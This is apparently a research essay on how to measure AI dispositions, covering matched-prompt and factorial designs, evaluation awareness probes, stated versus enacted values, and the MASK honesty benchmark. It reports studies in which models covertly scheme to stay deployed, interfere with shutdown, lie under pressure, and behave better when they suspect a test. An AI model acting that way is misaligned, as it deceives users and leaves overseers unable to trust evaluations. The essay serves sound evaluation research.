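An assistant that never deceives anyone in a test might deceive someone if it had more to gain or thought nobody was watching. To find out, a researcher has to compare what the model does in one situation with what it would do if one thing about that situation were different. Philosophers have long tried to define dispositions through counterfactual claims of this kind, and the counterexamples to their definitions describe problems that also arise in testing language models.

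### The simple conditional analysis

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dispositions* (2006) calls the basic definition of a disposition the simple conditional analysis. An object has a disposition to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C occurred. For example, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck.

In 1994, C. B. Martin described the electro-fink, a device that senses when a conductor is about to touch a dead wire and makes the wire live just before contact. The wire would conduct electricity if touched, but it is dead until then. The device can also work in reverse, turning off a live wire just before contact. *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism* (Schrenk, 2010) explains that Martin showed that a conditional such as "if touched, the wire would conduct electricity" is neither sufficient nor necessary for a disposition.

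In other cases, the disposition remains but something blocks its effect. A poison is still disposed to kill even if the person who swallows it could take an antidote in time, an example that *Teleological Dispositions* credits to Bird. Packing material similarly masks the fragility of a glass. An object can also behave as if it had a disposition it lacks. David Lewis imagined a Styrofoam dish that isn't fragile but would break if struck, because someone who hates the sound would hear it and tear the dish apart.

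Each case has a rough counterpart in model testing:

| Case | Philosophical example | Counterpart in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Fink | A device turns off a live wire just before contact | A hosting service switches to a more cautious model when a prompt looks risky |
| Mask or antidote | Packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking | The model recognizes the test and holds back |
| Mimicker | Someone tears up a dish that is not fragile | The model treats the scenario as fiction and plays the villain |

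A prompt leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so true finks are probably rare when researchers test a model directly. Masks, which make the measured rate too low, and mimickers, which make it too high, are a bigger worry. Researchers cannot detect either from the rate alone.

Two responses from the philosophical debate are useful for measurement. Choi and Gundersen build the interfering factor into the condition, so the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without its packing. A test report could similarly state how a model behaves when it does not suspect a test. Manley and Wasserman define a disposition by the proportion of specific scenarios satisfying condition C where the object would show behavior M. Their definition allows one object to be more strongly disposed than another, which a scaling curve requires, and closely resembles the mean rate of a behavior over a prompt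 distribution.

### Matched prompts and factorial designs

The experimental version of the counterfactual is a pair of prompts that match except for one factor. The factor might be what the model stands to lose, whether its goal conflicts with its users' goals, whether it has permission to act alone, or whether someone will review its actions. If p₁ is the rate of the behavior with the factor and p₀ the rate without it, then

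effect = logit(p₁) − logit(p₀)

Suppose a model suppresses a warning in 20 of 200 runs without a threat of replacement and in 40 of 200 runs with one. The log-odds are −2.20 and −1.39, so the threat raises the log-odds by 0.81 and multiplies the odds by 2.25. The standard error of this effect is the square root of 1/20 + 1/180 + 1/40 + 1/160, or about 0.29, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.4.

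A factorial design, in which the researcher sets every factor at random in each run, needs far fewer runs than testing one factor at a time. With 12 factors, each present half the time, 400 runs give about 200 with and 200 without each factor. Testing the factors one at a time, with 200 runs per condition, would take 200 runs for the baseline and 2,400 for the variations. The factorial estimates are also averages over many settings of the other factors, so they don't depend on a single baseline scenario.

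A factorial design can also show interactions, such as whether a threat matters more when the model has a goal to protect. But in a balanced design, the standard error of an interaction is about twice that of a single factor's effect, so interactions require about four times as many runs to estimate equally precisely.

To find out how an effect changes with model size, one can fit

log-odds = bₘ + (c + dx)F

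where bₘ is a separate baseline for each model, F is 1 if the factor is present and 0 if not, and x is the base-10 logarithm of model size. The effect is c when x is zero, and it changes by d per tenfold increase in size. The separate baselines prevent a general rise in the behavior from looking like a rise in sensitivity to the factor.

### Goals, pressure and conflict

*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) crossed two factors in 400 simulated workplace tasks. One was whether the prompt gave the agent a long-term goal, such as staying deployed. The other was pressure, such as a warning that it would be replaced if it failed. A judge model labeled a run as scheming if the agent covertly pursued a misaligned goal.

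| | No pressure | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| No long-term goal | 22–32% | 2 to 8.5 points higher |
| Long-term goal | 74–81% | Little further increase |

The ranges across models imply that the goal added between 1.8 and 2.7 to a model's log-odds of scheming, while pressure alone added between 0.1 and 0.4. With a goal, Qwen3-8B schemed in 81% of runs and the larger Qwen3-32B in 79%, a difference well within sampling error.

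However, the size of the goal effect is uncertain. Ruan and colleagues kept only scenarios in which at least one of four models had schemed when given both a goal and a hint. Because of this selection, removing the goal would tend to lower the scheming rate even if the goal had no effect, which is the circular analysis problem again. An agent that pursues a goal from its system prompt may also just be following instructions.

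The judge may also be unreliable. On 250 human-labeled runs, its accuracy and precision were both 83%, and it caught every case of scheming. These figures are possible together only if it labeled all 250 runs as scheming. The check therefore provides no evidence that the judge can recognize a run without scheming, and the 22–32% baseline may include many false positives.

Among their 12 factors, Järviniemi and colleagues found the largest effects from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between its goal and those of humans, telling it not to act in ways humans would disapprove of, and telling it to act independently or to consult humans. Of the significant effects that a stated goal or a goal conflict had on a particular model in a particular environment, 92% were increases in unsanctioned behavior. The direction was less consistent for threats, and even less consistent for oversight.

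Whether the unsanctioned action would work had little effect on how often models took it. A model that interferes with its shutdown to survive should stop when interference is pointless, while a model that merely tends to interfere with procedures might continue. The small effect is therefore some evidence against the idea that models act for the sake of consequences. But Järviniemi and colleagues note that their cues about whether an action would work were often subtle, while their descriptions of goal conflicts took up several paragraphs.

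Their evidence that more capable models respond more strongly to goal conflict is also weak, because it depends heavily on one environment. In that environment, a user tells the assistant to send an email opposing a hardware purchase, and not sending it counts as unsanctioned. Recent Claude models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict. When there was one, they often asked the user for clarification first, which may be reasonable. After the researchers removed this environment and three other ambiguous ones, the effects of goals and goal conflicts in the more capable half of the models became much smaller.

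More natural scenarios raise the opposite problem, because the behavior may hardly occur. On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Elstner describes a study that varied stakes, oversight and the agent's influence over the outcome in four realistic settings. Baseline scheming was near zero, with a maximum of 3% for one model in one setting. Prompts designed to encourage agency could produce high rates, but snippets from the prompts of real products rarely did. If the behavior never occurs under either version of a prompt, the data put almost no limit on the difference in log-odds.

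### Evaluation awareness

Changing an incentive can also make a prompt look more like a test. Järviniemi and colleagues used a judge to search the models' reasoning for suspicion that they were being tested. In the Claude 4.5 models, goal conflict increased the odds of such suspicion by up to a factor of two. If suspicion makes a model behave better, comparing the matched prompts will underestimate the effect of the incentive.

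This is a particular problem for scaling studies because evaluation awareness may itself change along the ladder. Suppose it completely suppresses a behavior that becomes more common with model size:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate when the model does not suspect a test | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Share of test runs in which it suspects one | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
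| Measured rate | 10% | 16% | 15% | 8% |

The disposition grows fourfold, but the measured curve rises and then falls below its starting point. A researcher who saw only the last row might conclude that the largest model is the safest.

The judge found suspicion in about 6% of runs for Claude Opus 4, 10% for Opus 4.1 and 23% for Opus 4.5, with the 11 environments weighted equally. These models differ in training but may not differ in size. Apollo Research and OpenAI reportedly saw evaluation awareness rise from 2% to 20.6% during a single OpenAI training run in 2025. If so, awareness can increase considerably without a change in model size.

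None of this establishes how much awareness of being tested changes behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues considered estimating its effect on unsanctioned behavior but found that their data did not provide strong evidence. Ruan and colleagues saw no signs of awareness in the reasoning of their older models, though they acknowledged that a model may not write down everything that influences it.

### The claimed power law

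Researchers can also look for evaluation awareness in a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing text. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) used linear probes for this in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*. They averaged the activations separately for the test and deployment versions of 203 contrasting examples and used the difference between the averages as a direction. They then scored each of 400 other prompts by how far its activations lay along that direction.

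They measured the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt of one type scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt of the other. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. For each model, they used the layer whose AUROC was furthest from 0.5. They report that the distance from 0.5 follows a power law across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, and that this law can be used to forecast deceptive behavior in larger models.

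The evidence for a scaling law is weak. Chaudhary and colleagues give no exponent, and the distance cannot exceed 0.5, so a rising power law must eventually fail. The main analysis covers only ten named models across four families, and five of the ten are Gemma 3 models. The researchers excluded Qwen models, which did not show the expected rise, because they may have been exposed to test data. Choosing the best layer also favors larger models, which usually have more layers and so more chances of a high score.

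*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) applied a similar method to 11 models from three families, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. Manek also asked each model directly whether each of the 400 prompts came from an evaluation or from deployment.

| Model | Probe AUROC | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.71 | 56% |
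| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.79 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.79 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.69 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.75 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.73 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.76 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.66 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.59 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.87 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.69 | 52% |

The probe score has no steady trend in Qwen and falls with size in Gemma. Manek found no sign that the models had memorized the test prompts. His Gemma models are from an earlier generation than those in the original study, so the two sets of results do not directly contradict each other. However, they count against a law that holds for every model family.

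### What a probe shows about behavior

A high AUROC shows that a simple direction in the activations separates two sets of prompts, but not that the model uses this information. In Manek's study, the smallest Llama model had the highest probe score but did no better than chance when asked directly, though only 60% of its answers were readable. Even a correct answer to a direct question would not show that the model detects tests unprompted, or that it behaves differently when it does.

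The direction may not represent testing. Benchmark questions often have a distinctive format, and *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) argues from experiments on one Llama model that probes sensitive to this format can be mistaken for detectors of evaluation awareness. But *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites work by Devbunova that recovered a real signal by applying the same factorial logic to activations, using paired prompts that varied format and context separately.

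*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports the most damaging result for the scaling claim. Changing the contrasting prompts within a single design reproduced both the published rise with model size and the published fall. The models' ranking also depended on the prompts, so adding test items would not help, although averaging over many contrasting prompts would. A direction built to carry no information about evaluation still recovered much of each published score. Probe studies do not yet establish whether evaluation awareness rises with model size.

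To test whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior, researchers have to change that awareness while keeping the task the same. They can add or remove signs of a test in the prompt, or push the model's activations along the probe's direction. A control that pushes equally hard in a random direction is important because any large disturbance might change what the model does.

### Comparing tests with natural usage

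Evaluators can also compare behavior on test prompts and on prompts that resemble ordinary use. The two sets should match in task, length, tools and opportunity for the behavior. Otherwise, a difference in rates may reflect the tasks rather than the signs of testing. It helps to check whether a judge, or the model itself in a separate conversation, can tell the sets apart. If the sets are easier to tell apart for some models on the ladder, the comparison may itself introduce a trend.

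Dropping every run in which the model says it may be in a test can bias the results. The scenarios with the strongest incentives may also look the most artificial, so the remaining runs could have weaker incentives. They could also include runs in which the model recognized the test without saying so. It is better to report the rates with and without the flagged runs, along with the share of runs flagged for each model. If dropping them changes the sign of the slope, the test does not support a claim about how the disposition scales.

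## Comparing what models say they value with what they do

Asking models about their dispositions is faster and less expensive than putting them in realistic situations. A questionnaire needs no tools or simulated users, and the same items work for every model on a ladder, including small base models. But the answers predict behavior only if a model's stated values match its enacted values, meaning those implied by its choices in concrete situations. Many papers call these stated and revealed preferences, terms borrowed from economics.

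### Rankings of values

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, compared what models say they value with what they do, using 16 values such as privacy, truthfulness and care. To find how the models ranked the values when asked, they had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet say which of two values mattered more. The 1,200 questions covered every pair in both orders and five wordings.

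The enacted ranking came from the model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas. In one of them, the model discovers that another AI has been manipulating its test results, but exposing the manipulation would halt promising trials for terminally ill patients. A language model had listed the values behind each action. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for those behind the alternative. The Elo system, which is used to rate chess players, turned these wins and losses into a ranking.

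The rank correlation between the stated and enacted rankings was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked and first in their choices. But the rankings cover only 16 values, and if we treat those as a random sample, the 95% intervals are wide, from about −0.58 to 0.40 for GPT-4o and from −0.70 to 0.21 for Claude. These results count against a close match, but they don't show that the models do the opposite of what they say.

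Chiu and colleagues also found that enacted rankings were more consistent than stated ones. They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. For Claude, alpha was 0.762 for enacted values and 0.550 for stated ones. For GPT-4o, it was 0.692 and 0.629. But they compared enacted rankings across five subject areas and stated rankings across five question wordings, so the difference may partly reflect how much each kind of change disrupts the rankings.

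### Counting mismatches

The size of the gap also depends on how researchers score it. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked models about 56 values in 132 settings, each pairing one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics, such as work or religion. Each model rated its agreement with a value and separately chose between two actions, one expressing the value and one rejecting it. For example, when the setting was health in Nigeria, GPT-4o-mini rejected social power but chose an action that expressed it.

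Their main measure is the F1 score. If B is the number of cases in which a model rejects the value both times, and M the number of mismatches, then

F1 = 2B / (2B + M)

Only 14–19% of the 7,392 cases were mismatches, despite the low scores. Models endorse most of the values, so B is small and F1 is low even when mismatches are uncommon. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance and estimate that random answers would score about 0.3. The last two columns of the table below are approximations derived from their counts and average scores. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

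| Model | Mismatches | F1 for rejections | F1 for endorsements | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.2% | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.5% | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | 14.2% | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.41 |

GPT-4o has fewer mismatches than GPT-4o-mini but a lower F1 for rejections, so which model has the larger gap between stated values and actions depends on the score. A low mismatch rate can also be misleading. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the action expressing the value about 97% of the time, regardless of what it had said before, and always choosing that action would have given it a mismatch rate of only about 21%.

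In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 general questions, asked each in ten paraphrases, and compared the probability that a model endorsed a principle with the probability that it followed that principle in related scenarios. The average absolute difference was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Sampling noise inflates this measure because absolute differences cannot cancel out. With ten answers in each condition, a model that picked at random in both would show an average difference of about 0.18. Some of the pairs also don't test a model's own values. One general question asks whether people put looks above money when choosing a partner, and the paired scenario has the model choose a partner as "Peter." A model can answer yes to the question and still pick the wealthier partner without contradicting itself.

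### Personality questionnaires and behavior

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 instruction-tuned models two standard questionnaires, one on personality and one on self-control. They then measured risk-taking, social bias, two aspects of honesty, and sycophancy. In the risk task, the model is told that good cards earn points and bad ones lose them, then chooses how many of 32 cards to turn over.

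Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of these, 52% were in the direction expected from studies of humans, compared with 50% by chance. This is weaker evidence of a gap between self-description and behavior than it seems, because a model could describe itself accurately without sharing the human link between, say, extraversion and risk-taking. The analysis for each model also relied on differences between repeated runs, and instruction tuning had made most self-descriptions more stable, which left little variation for predicting behavior.

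Another experiment by Han and colleagues avoids this problem. When they told models to play an agreeable character, self-reported agreeableness rose sharply, but the models' tendency to switch to the user's side on moral dilemmas changed little and inconsistently. So a prompt can change a questionnaire score without reliably changing the behavior the score is supposed to predict.

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues at Google Research (2026) matched questions to behavior more closely in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*. They turned questionnaire statements on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness into situational judgment tests, which describe a realistic situation and ask for a choice of action. For example, they changed "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" to a statement about the advice the model gives to people who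 are upset at someone. A language model then wrote scenarios in which a user asks for advice and has two options, one that fits the statement and one that contradicts it. The team kept only the scenarios that three human reviewers had all approved, a total of 2,262 based on 155 statements.

The researchers sampled 20 free-form answers per scenario from each of 25 models, and a judge model matched each answer to one of the two actions. For the comparison with self-reports, they used only scenarios on which human annotators disagreed, because a model may reasonably set aside a general tendency when one action is clearly right. Every model rated itself below the midpoint of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

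However, the two midpoints do not correspond. A self-rating of 3 out of 7 doesn't imply any particular share of scenarios, and more tempting offers would raise every model's rate. The stronger evidence is that self-ratings often failed to predict which models would behave more impulsively, empathetically or assertively than others.

### Allowing neutral answers

Most of these studies force models to choose between options when measuring stated values, enacted values, or both. Mahajan and colleagues used the values and dilemmas from Chiu and colleagues' study to test what happens when 24 models can also answer "equal" or "it depends." They dropped these neutral answers before ranking the values. The last column shows the correlation, across 16 models, between general capability and how closely the stated and enacted rankings matched.

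| Stated values | Enacted values | Match between the rankings | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B | −0.20 (p = 0.47) |
| Neutral allowed | Forced choice | Generally higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B | 0.58 (p = 0.02) |
| Neutral allowed | Neutral allowed | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 (p = 0.88) |

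A forced answer to a question on which the model has no clear preference is mostly noise, and noise weakens correlations. If each ranking has a reliability, meaning the correlation we would expect between two independent measurements of it, then approximately

measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of stated × reliability of enacted)

With a true correlation of 0.8 and reliabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, the measured correlation would be about 0.37.

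Chiu and colleagues forced choices when measuring both stated values and behavior, so their correlations of −0.115 and −0.318 could rise considerably if GPT-4o and Claude were free to give neutral answers about their stated values. Noise cannot turn a positive correlation negative on average, but with only 16 values it could easily do so in a single measurement. The other studies have a similar problem. Gu and colleagues required a yes or no, and Shen and colleagues reduced averaged ratings to agreement or disagreement, so a very slight inclination counted as much as a firm one. Taubenfeld and colleagues forced a recommendation because most models otherwise often said that both options were possible. The wide gap these studies report may therefore partly reflect weak preferences that the format made look definite.

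The higher correlation of 0.7, though, covers only the comparisons on which a model gave a non-neutral answer, so it would be a mistake to treat it as the corrected figure. Between 48% and 100% of the stated answers were neutral, depending on the model, and the ranking leaves them out. At 90% neutral, 1,200 questions would leave 120 answers, or 15 per value. Mahajan and colleagues also rewrote the questions when they added neutral options, so some of the improvement may come from the new wording.

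They also put each model's own stated ranking in its system prompt, with instructions to follow it, to test whether stated values can guide choices. This rarely brought the enacted ranking closer to the stated one, and for Claude models it made the match worse. If a stated ranking has little effect even when it is in the prompt, it probably isn't what normally determines the model's choices.

### Described choices and real tasks

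Most "enacted" values in these studies are still answers about described scenarios. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) criticizes Gu and colleagues for this, arguing that a model told it controls a car has no reason to think the choice is real. In the paper's experiments, 20 models chose between two tasks and then had to start the one they chose. The tasks included sorting lists, answering questions from Quora, and professional assignments.

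All 20 models avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The pooled effect was −310 Elo points, so a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. A dilemma about whether to lie would not reveal this behavior, since a model that avoids the question never has to lie. But Wang and colleagues did not measure a stated ranking for comparison, and it is unclear whether a model has anything at stake when it has to write one text instead of another.

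*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) does make the comparison, with results more favorable to self-reports. Models rated their motivation for individual tasks and, in separate sessions, chose between two tasks and did the one they chose. The larger the difference in reported motivation, the more likely a model was to choose the task it had rated higher. When a model chose the same task twice, it had rated that task 12 points higher than the other on average. When it switched, the ratings did not differ significantly, which fits the idea that weak preferences explain some of the apparent gap between what models say and do. The models also rated the same tasks they chose between, whereas a model asked a general question about privacy has to guess which situations the researcher has in mind.

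*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), the broadest study that includes agent tasks, found that models predicted their own behavior poorly. In nine evaluations, models estimated their rates of a behavior under different conditions. For example, on a sycophancy test, a model estimated how often it would give up a correct answer in each exam subject. The correlation between predicted and measured rates averaged 0.04. On the three evaluations of policy violations and misalignment in agents, it was 0.01, 0.08 and 0.19.

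Giving the models the exact test questions raised the average to 0.24, but asking them to make the same predictions about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. The models thus seem to rely on general knowledge of how AI assistants behave, which researchers could mistake for self-knowledge without this control. On harmful behaviors, models also gave rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. For agent tasks, even the exact questions included only the opening situation, so the predictions may have failed partly because long interactions are hard to predict.

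Evidence from real usage is scarcer. Chiu and colleagues cite an analysis of values expressed in users' conversations with Claude, but object that how users frame their requests shapes which values appear. A model that mostly helps with programming has few chances to show whether it values privacy over care. None of the studies above compares stated values with behavior in deployment.

### The gap as a scaling curve

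The existing evidence doesn't support a particular trend in the gap between stated values and behavior as models get larger. Mahajan and colleagues found a better match in more capable models under only one of three protocols, and even there the correlation was weaker when computed on scores instead of ranks (0.42, p = 0.11). In Han and colleagues' study, associations followed the human pattern in 43–50% of cases for small Llama and Qwen models, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, but only the Qwen3 235B result was reliably above chance. Blandfort and Pawar found no significant difference in self-prediction between frontier models and smaller ones. All these comparisons mix models from different developers or generations, so none is a scaling law.

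The gap between stated and enacted values can also change when only one of them changes. Chiu and colleagues found that enacted rankings were similar across sizes in six model families, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, but differed considerably in three others. Where enacted values don't change with size, any trend in the gap must come from what the models say they value. On Taubenfeld and colleagues' tests, models below 25 billion parameters often matched human consensus at rates only slightly above chance. Their choices may reflect trouble understanding the situation. If so, the gap could narrow with size because larger models are more capable.

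Most of these studies summarize the gap with a correlation, which is a poor quantity to put on the vertical axis. Suppose the true correlation between stated and enacted values is 0.8 at every size, but larger models answer more reliably:

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of each ranking | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| True correlation | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Measured correlation | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.72 |

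The measured match triples even though the relationship between what the models say and what they choose stays the same. This is a realistic concern because Wang and colleagues found that more capable models made fewer contradictory choices between tasks.

A rank correlation also doesn't reflect how far apart the two measures are. A model that predicts rates of 5%, 10% and 15% for three harmful behaviors, but shows them 25%, 30% and 35% of the time, has a perfect rank correlation of 1, even though it understates each rate by 20 points. A model that predicts 20%, 22% and 21%, but shows 21%, 20% and 22%, has a rank correlation of −0.5, even though every prediction is within two points of the actual rate.

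Some models have no usable ranking. Mahajan and colleagues excluded models that gave neutral answers more than 99% of the time, while Blandfort and Pawar scored a constant prediction as zero. If such answers are more common at one end of a scaling ladder, the choice between excluding them and scoring them as zero can create or remove a trend.

### Reporting both measures

A study that uses a questionnaire alongside behavior can avoid most of these problems with the following procedure:

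1. Choose specific behaviors, and ask about the same situations in which you will measure them. Have the model estimate how often it would show each behavior, so that both measures are rates.
2. Ask the same question about AI assistants in general. If those answers predict the model's behavior equally well, its self-report adds nothing specific to that model.
3. Run both measures with and without neutral options, in all four combinations. Report the share of neutral answers for every model, including models that give almost nothing else.
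4. Repeat each measure with different wordings and scenarios, and report its reliability at each model size.
5. Have the models carry out at least some of the choices, ideally as agents. Label the remaining results as choices in described scenarios.
6. Plot the stated and enacted rates as separate curves against model size, followed by the signed difference between them. Use log-odds if the rates are close to 0 or 1, and resample models as well as questions for the error bars. A rank correlation can go in a supplementary table, next to the number of values behind it.

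## Measuring honesty separately from knowledge

A model that tells a user something false may be lying, or it may believe what it says. A true statement is also ambiguous, because a model that wants to mislead someone but has its facts wrong can end up telling the truth. For a question with two possible answers, there are four cases:

| | Statement matches belief | Statement contradicts belief |
|---|---|---|
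| **Belief is true** | Honest and true | A lie, and false |
| **Belief is false** | An honest mistake | A lie that happens to be true |

A truthfulness score counts true statements, wherever they come from. If a model's beliefs are true on a share a of the questions, and its statements match its beliefs with probability h, then

truthfulness = ah + (1 − a)(1 − h)

When h is 80%, raising a from 60% to 90% raises truthfulness from 56% to 74%. When h is 40%, the same gain in knowledge lowers truthfulness from 48% to 42%, because the model has more true beliefs to contradict.

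The best-known truthfulness test is TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions about common misconceptions. *TruthfulQA* (2021) found that larger models generally did worse than smaller ones in the same family. Among newer models, the larger ones do better. Neither trend is evidence about honesty, because the test doesn't establish what a model believes.

A current model can also be more accurate than its predecessor without being more honest. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 is more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but makes up factual claims slightly more often, and that it sometimes stated answers confidently when it was unsure.

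### How MASK works

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tried to measure honesty directly. They wrote 1,500 test items, each built around a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has four steps:

1. **Elicit the belief.** The researchers ask about the proposition three times under a neutral prompt. If it is a yes-or-no matter, they also ask two related questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no stable belief.
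2. **Apply pressure.** A separate prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, for instance by asking it to continue a draft that already contains a falsehood. The prompt must not offer new evidence, since that could change the belief.
3. **Extract the answers.** A judge model works out which answer the statement and the belief each imply. A vague phrase such as "some people say" counts as no answer.
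4. **Compare them.** If the statement and the belief differ, the model has lied. Evasive answers and items without a stable belief do not count as lies.

"Belief" here means only a consistent answer given without pressure, which avoids the question of whether language models really believe things. The automated labels matched human labels on 86.4% of 150 examples. When the researchers asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, its answers matched the labels in 83.6% of the cases that were not evasive.

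MASK checks each response against a single proposition, so it can miss lies about anything else. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) found low agreement between MASK's labels and those of a judge that read the whole conversation. The judge often found lies in responses that MASK labeled honest. The paper argues that this matters less for comparing models, which is reasonable if MASK misses a similar share of lies in each. If larger models told more of the lies that MASK misses, the scaling curve would understate the increase in lying.

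### The trend with scale

Ren and colleagues tested about 30 models and scored honesty as 1 − P(lie), the share of all items on which the model did not lie. Across 27 of the models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty, so models trained with more compute tended to know more but lie more often.

However, a model can lie on this test only on items where it has a stable belief, and small models have fewer stable beliefs. Suppose a small model has a stable belief on 50% of the items and a large one on 90%. On those items, each model states its belief 60% of the time and lies the other 40%. The small model is then honest on 30% of all items and lies on 20%, while the large one is honest on 54% and lies on 36%.

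| Score | Small model | Large model | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest statements, out of all items | 30% | 54% | Rises |
| Items without a lie, out of all items | 80% | 64% | Falls |
| Honest statements, out of items with a stable belief | 60% | 60% | Flat |

All three are defensible descriptions of the same answers, but the last is the only one that isolates the disposition. Only the main MASK score falls.

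The published results let us check how much this matters on a real model ladder. The last column below leaves out every item on which the model evaded or had no stable belief.

| Qwen 2.5 model | Accuracy | Honest | Lie | Items without a lie | Honest ÷ (honest + lie) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 20.8% | 15.9% | 15.4% | 84.6% | 51% |
| 1.5B | 28.8% | 25.7% | 26.9% | 73.1% | 49% |
| 3B | 46.8% | 30.7% | 33.8% | 66.2% | 48% |
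| 7B | 51.6% | 28.9% | 39.0% | 61.0% | 43% |
| 14B | 64.4% | 26.5% | 47.7% | 52.3% | 36% |
| 32B | 63.7% | 28.7% | 43.9% | 56.1% | 40% |
| 72B | 66.0% | 23.2% | 49.2% | 50.8% | 32% |

The main score falls by 34 points and the ratio by 19, so the denominator explains part of the decline in this family, but probably not all. The ratio shows no such decline in other families. It is 44%, 38% and 44% for the 8B, 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1, and 44%, 36%, 34% and 44% for four sizes of Qwen 1.5.

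In the comments on *The MASK Benchmark*, the LessWrong post that announced the test, a reader proposed this ratio and calculated that it weakens the correlation between honesty and accuracy from −0.72 to −0.57. The MASK team replied that evasions should stay in the denominator because a model that always evades never tells an outright lie. In an appendix, the team drops only the items without a stable belief. The correlation with compute is then weaker but still negative, and it disappears when a model counts as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts. For the models tested, the post seems right to conclude that honesty does not improve with scale, and to avoid claiming with confidence that it gets worse.

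### Different items for different models

The team's reply raises another problem, because dropping items without a stable belief leaves each model with a different test. Suppose the large model in the earlier example is honest on 60% of the items that both models know about, but only 40% of the additional items. Its honesty given a belief is then (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4)/0.9, or 51%. It appears nine points less honest than the small model, even though the two behave identically on the items both know about. Ren and colleagues explain their remaining negative correlation in roughly this way, suggesting that larger models tend to lie about the extra things they know.

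One remedy is to compare models only on items where all of them have a stable belief, much as De Marez and colleagues matched items in their sycophancy study. But the remaining items will mostly be easy ones, because they are limited to those on which the smallest model has a stable belief.

Another option is to use the MASK items in which the prompt supplies the relevant fact and then encourages the model to misstate it. Differences in background knowledge hardly matter for these items, which make up 27% of the private test set according to Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *MASK*. Plotting a separate curve for them would be a useful check, though very small models might still misread the prompt.

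According to the same page, the contributors wrote their pressure prompts to target seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B and 70B but not 405B. Prompts that work on the targeted models may work less well on others. This could partly explain why the 70B model lied on 43.5% of items and the 405B model on only 28.0%. A scaling study should use prompts that nobody tuned against the models it compares, or tune them equally against every size.

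### Newer results

Many newer models score far higher on MASK than those in the original study. Scores on the leaderboard now range from about 42% to 96%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of figures published by Anthropic, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Size is unlikely to be the main reason. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), training the model to be honest reduced how often it lied. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) raised the score of Llama 3.3 70B from 53.6% to 81.2% by changing its activations, without adding parameters. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a study that used MASK's method and found different levels of honesty in model families of similar size and accuracy. A plot of honesty against compute for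 models from many developers would therefore mostly reflect differences in how developers trained them.

Unusually, Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives the score with two different denominators. Both versions count evasions as honest, but the second excludes items on which the model's belief was unclear.

| Model | Honesty, all items | Honesty, items with a clear belief | Implied share with a clear belief |
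|---|---|---|---|
| Code World Model (CWM) | 52.6% | 44.8% | 86% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 52.0% | 48.4% | 93% |
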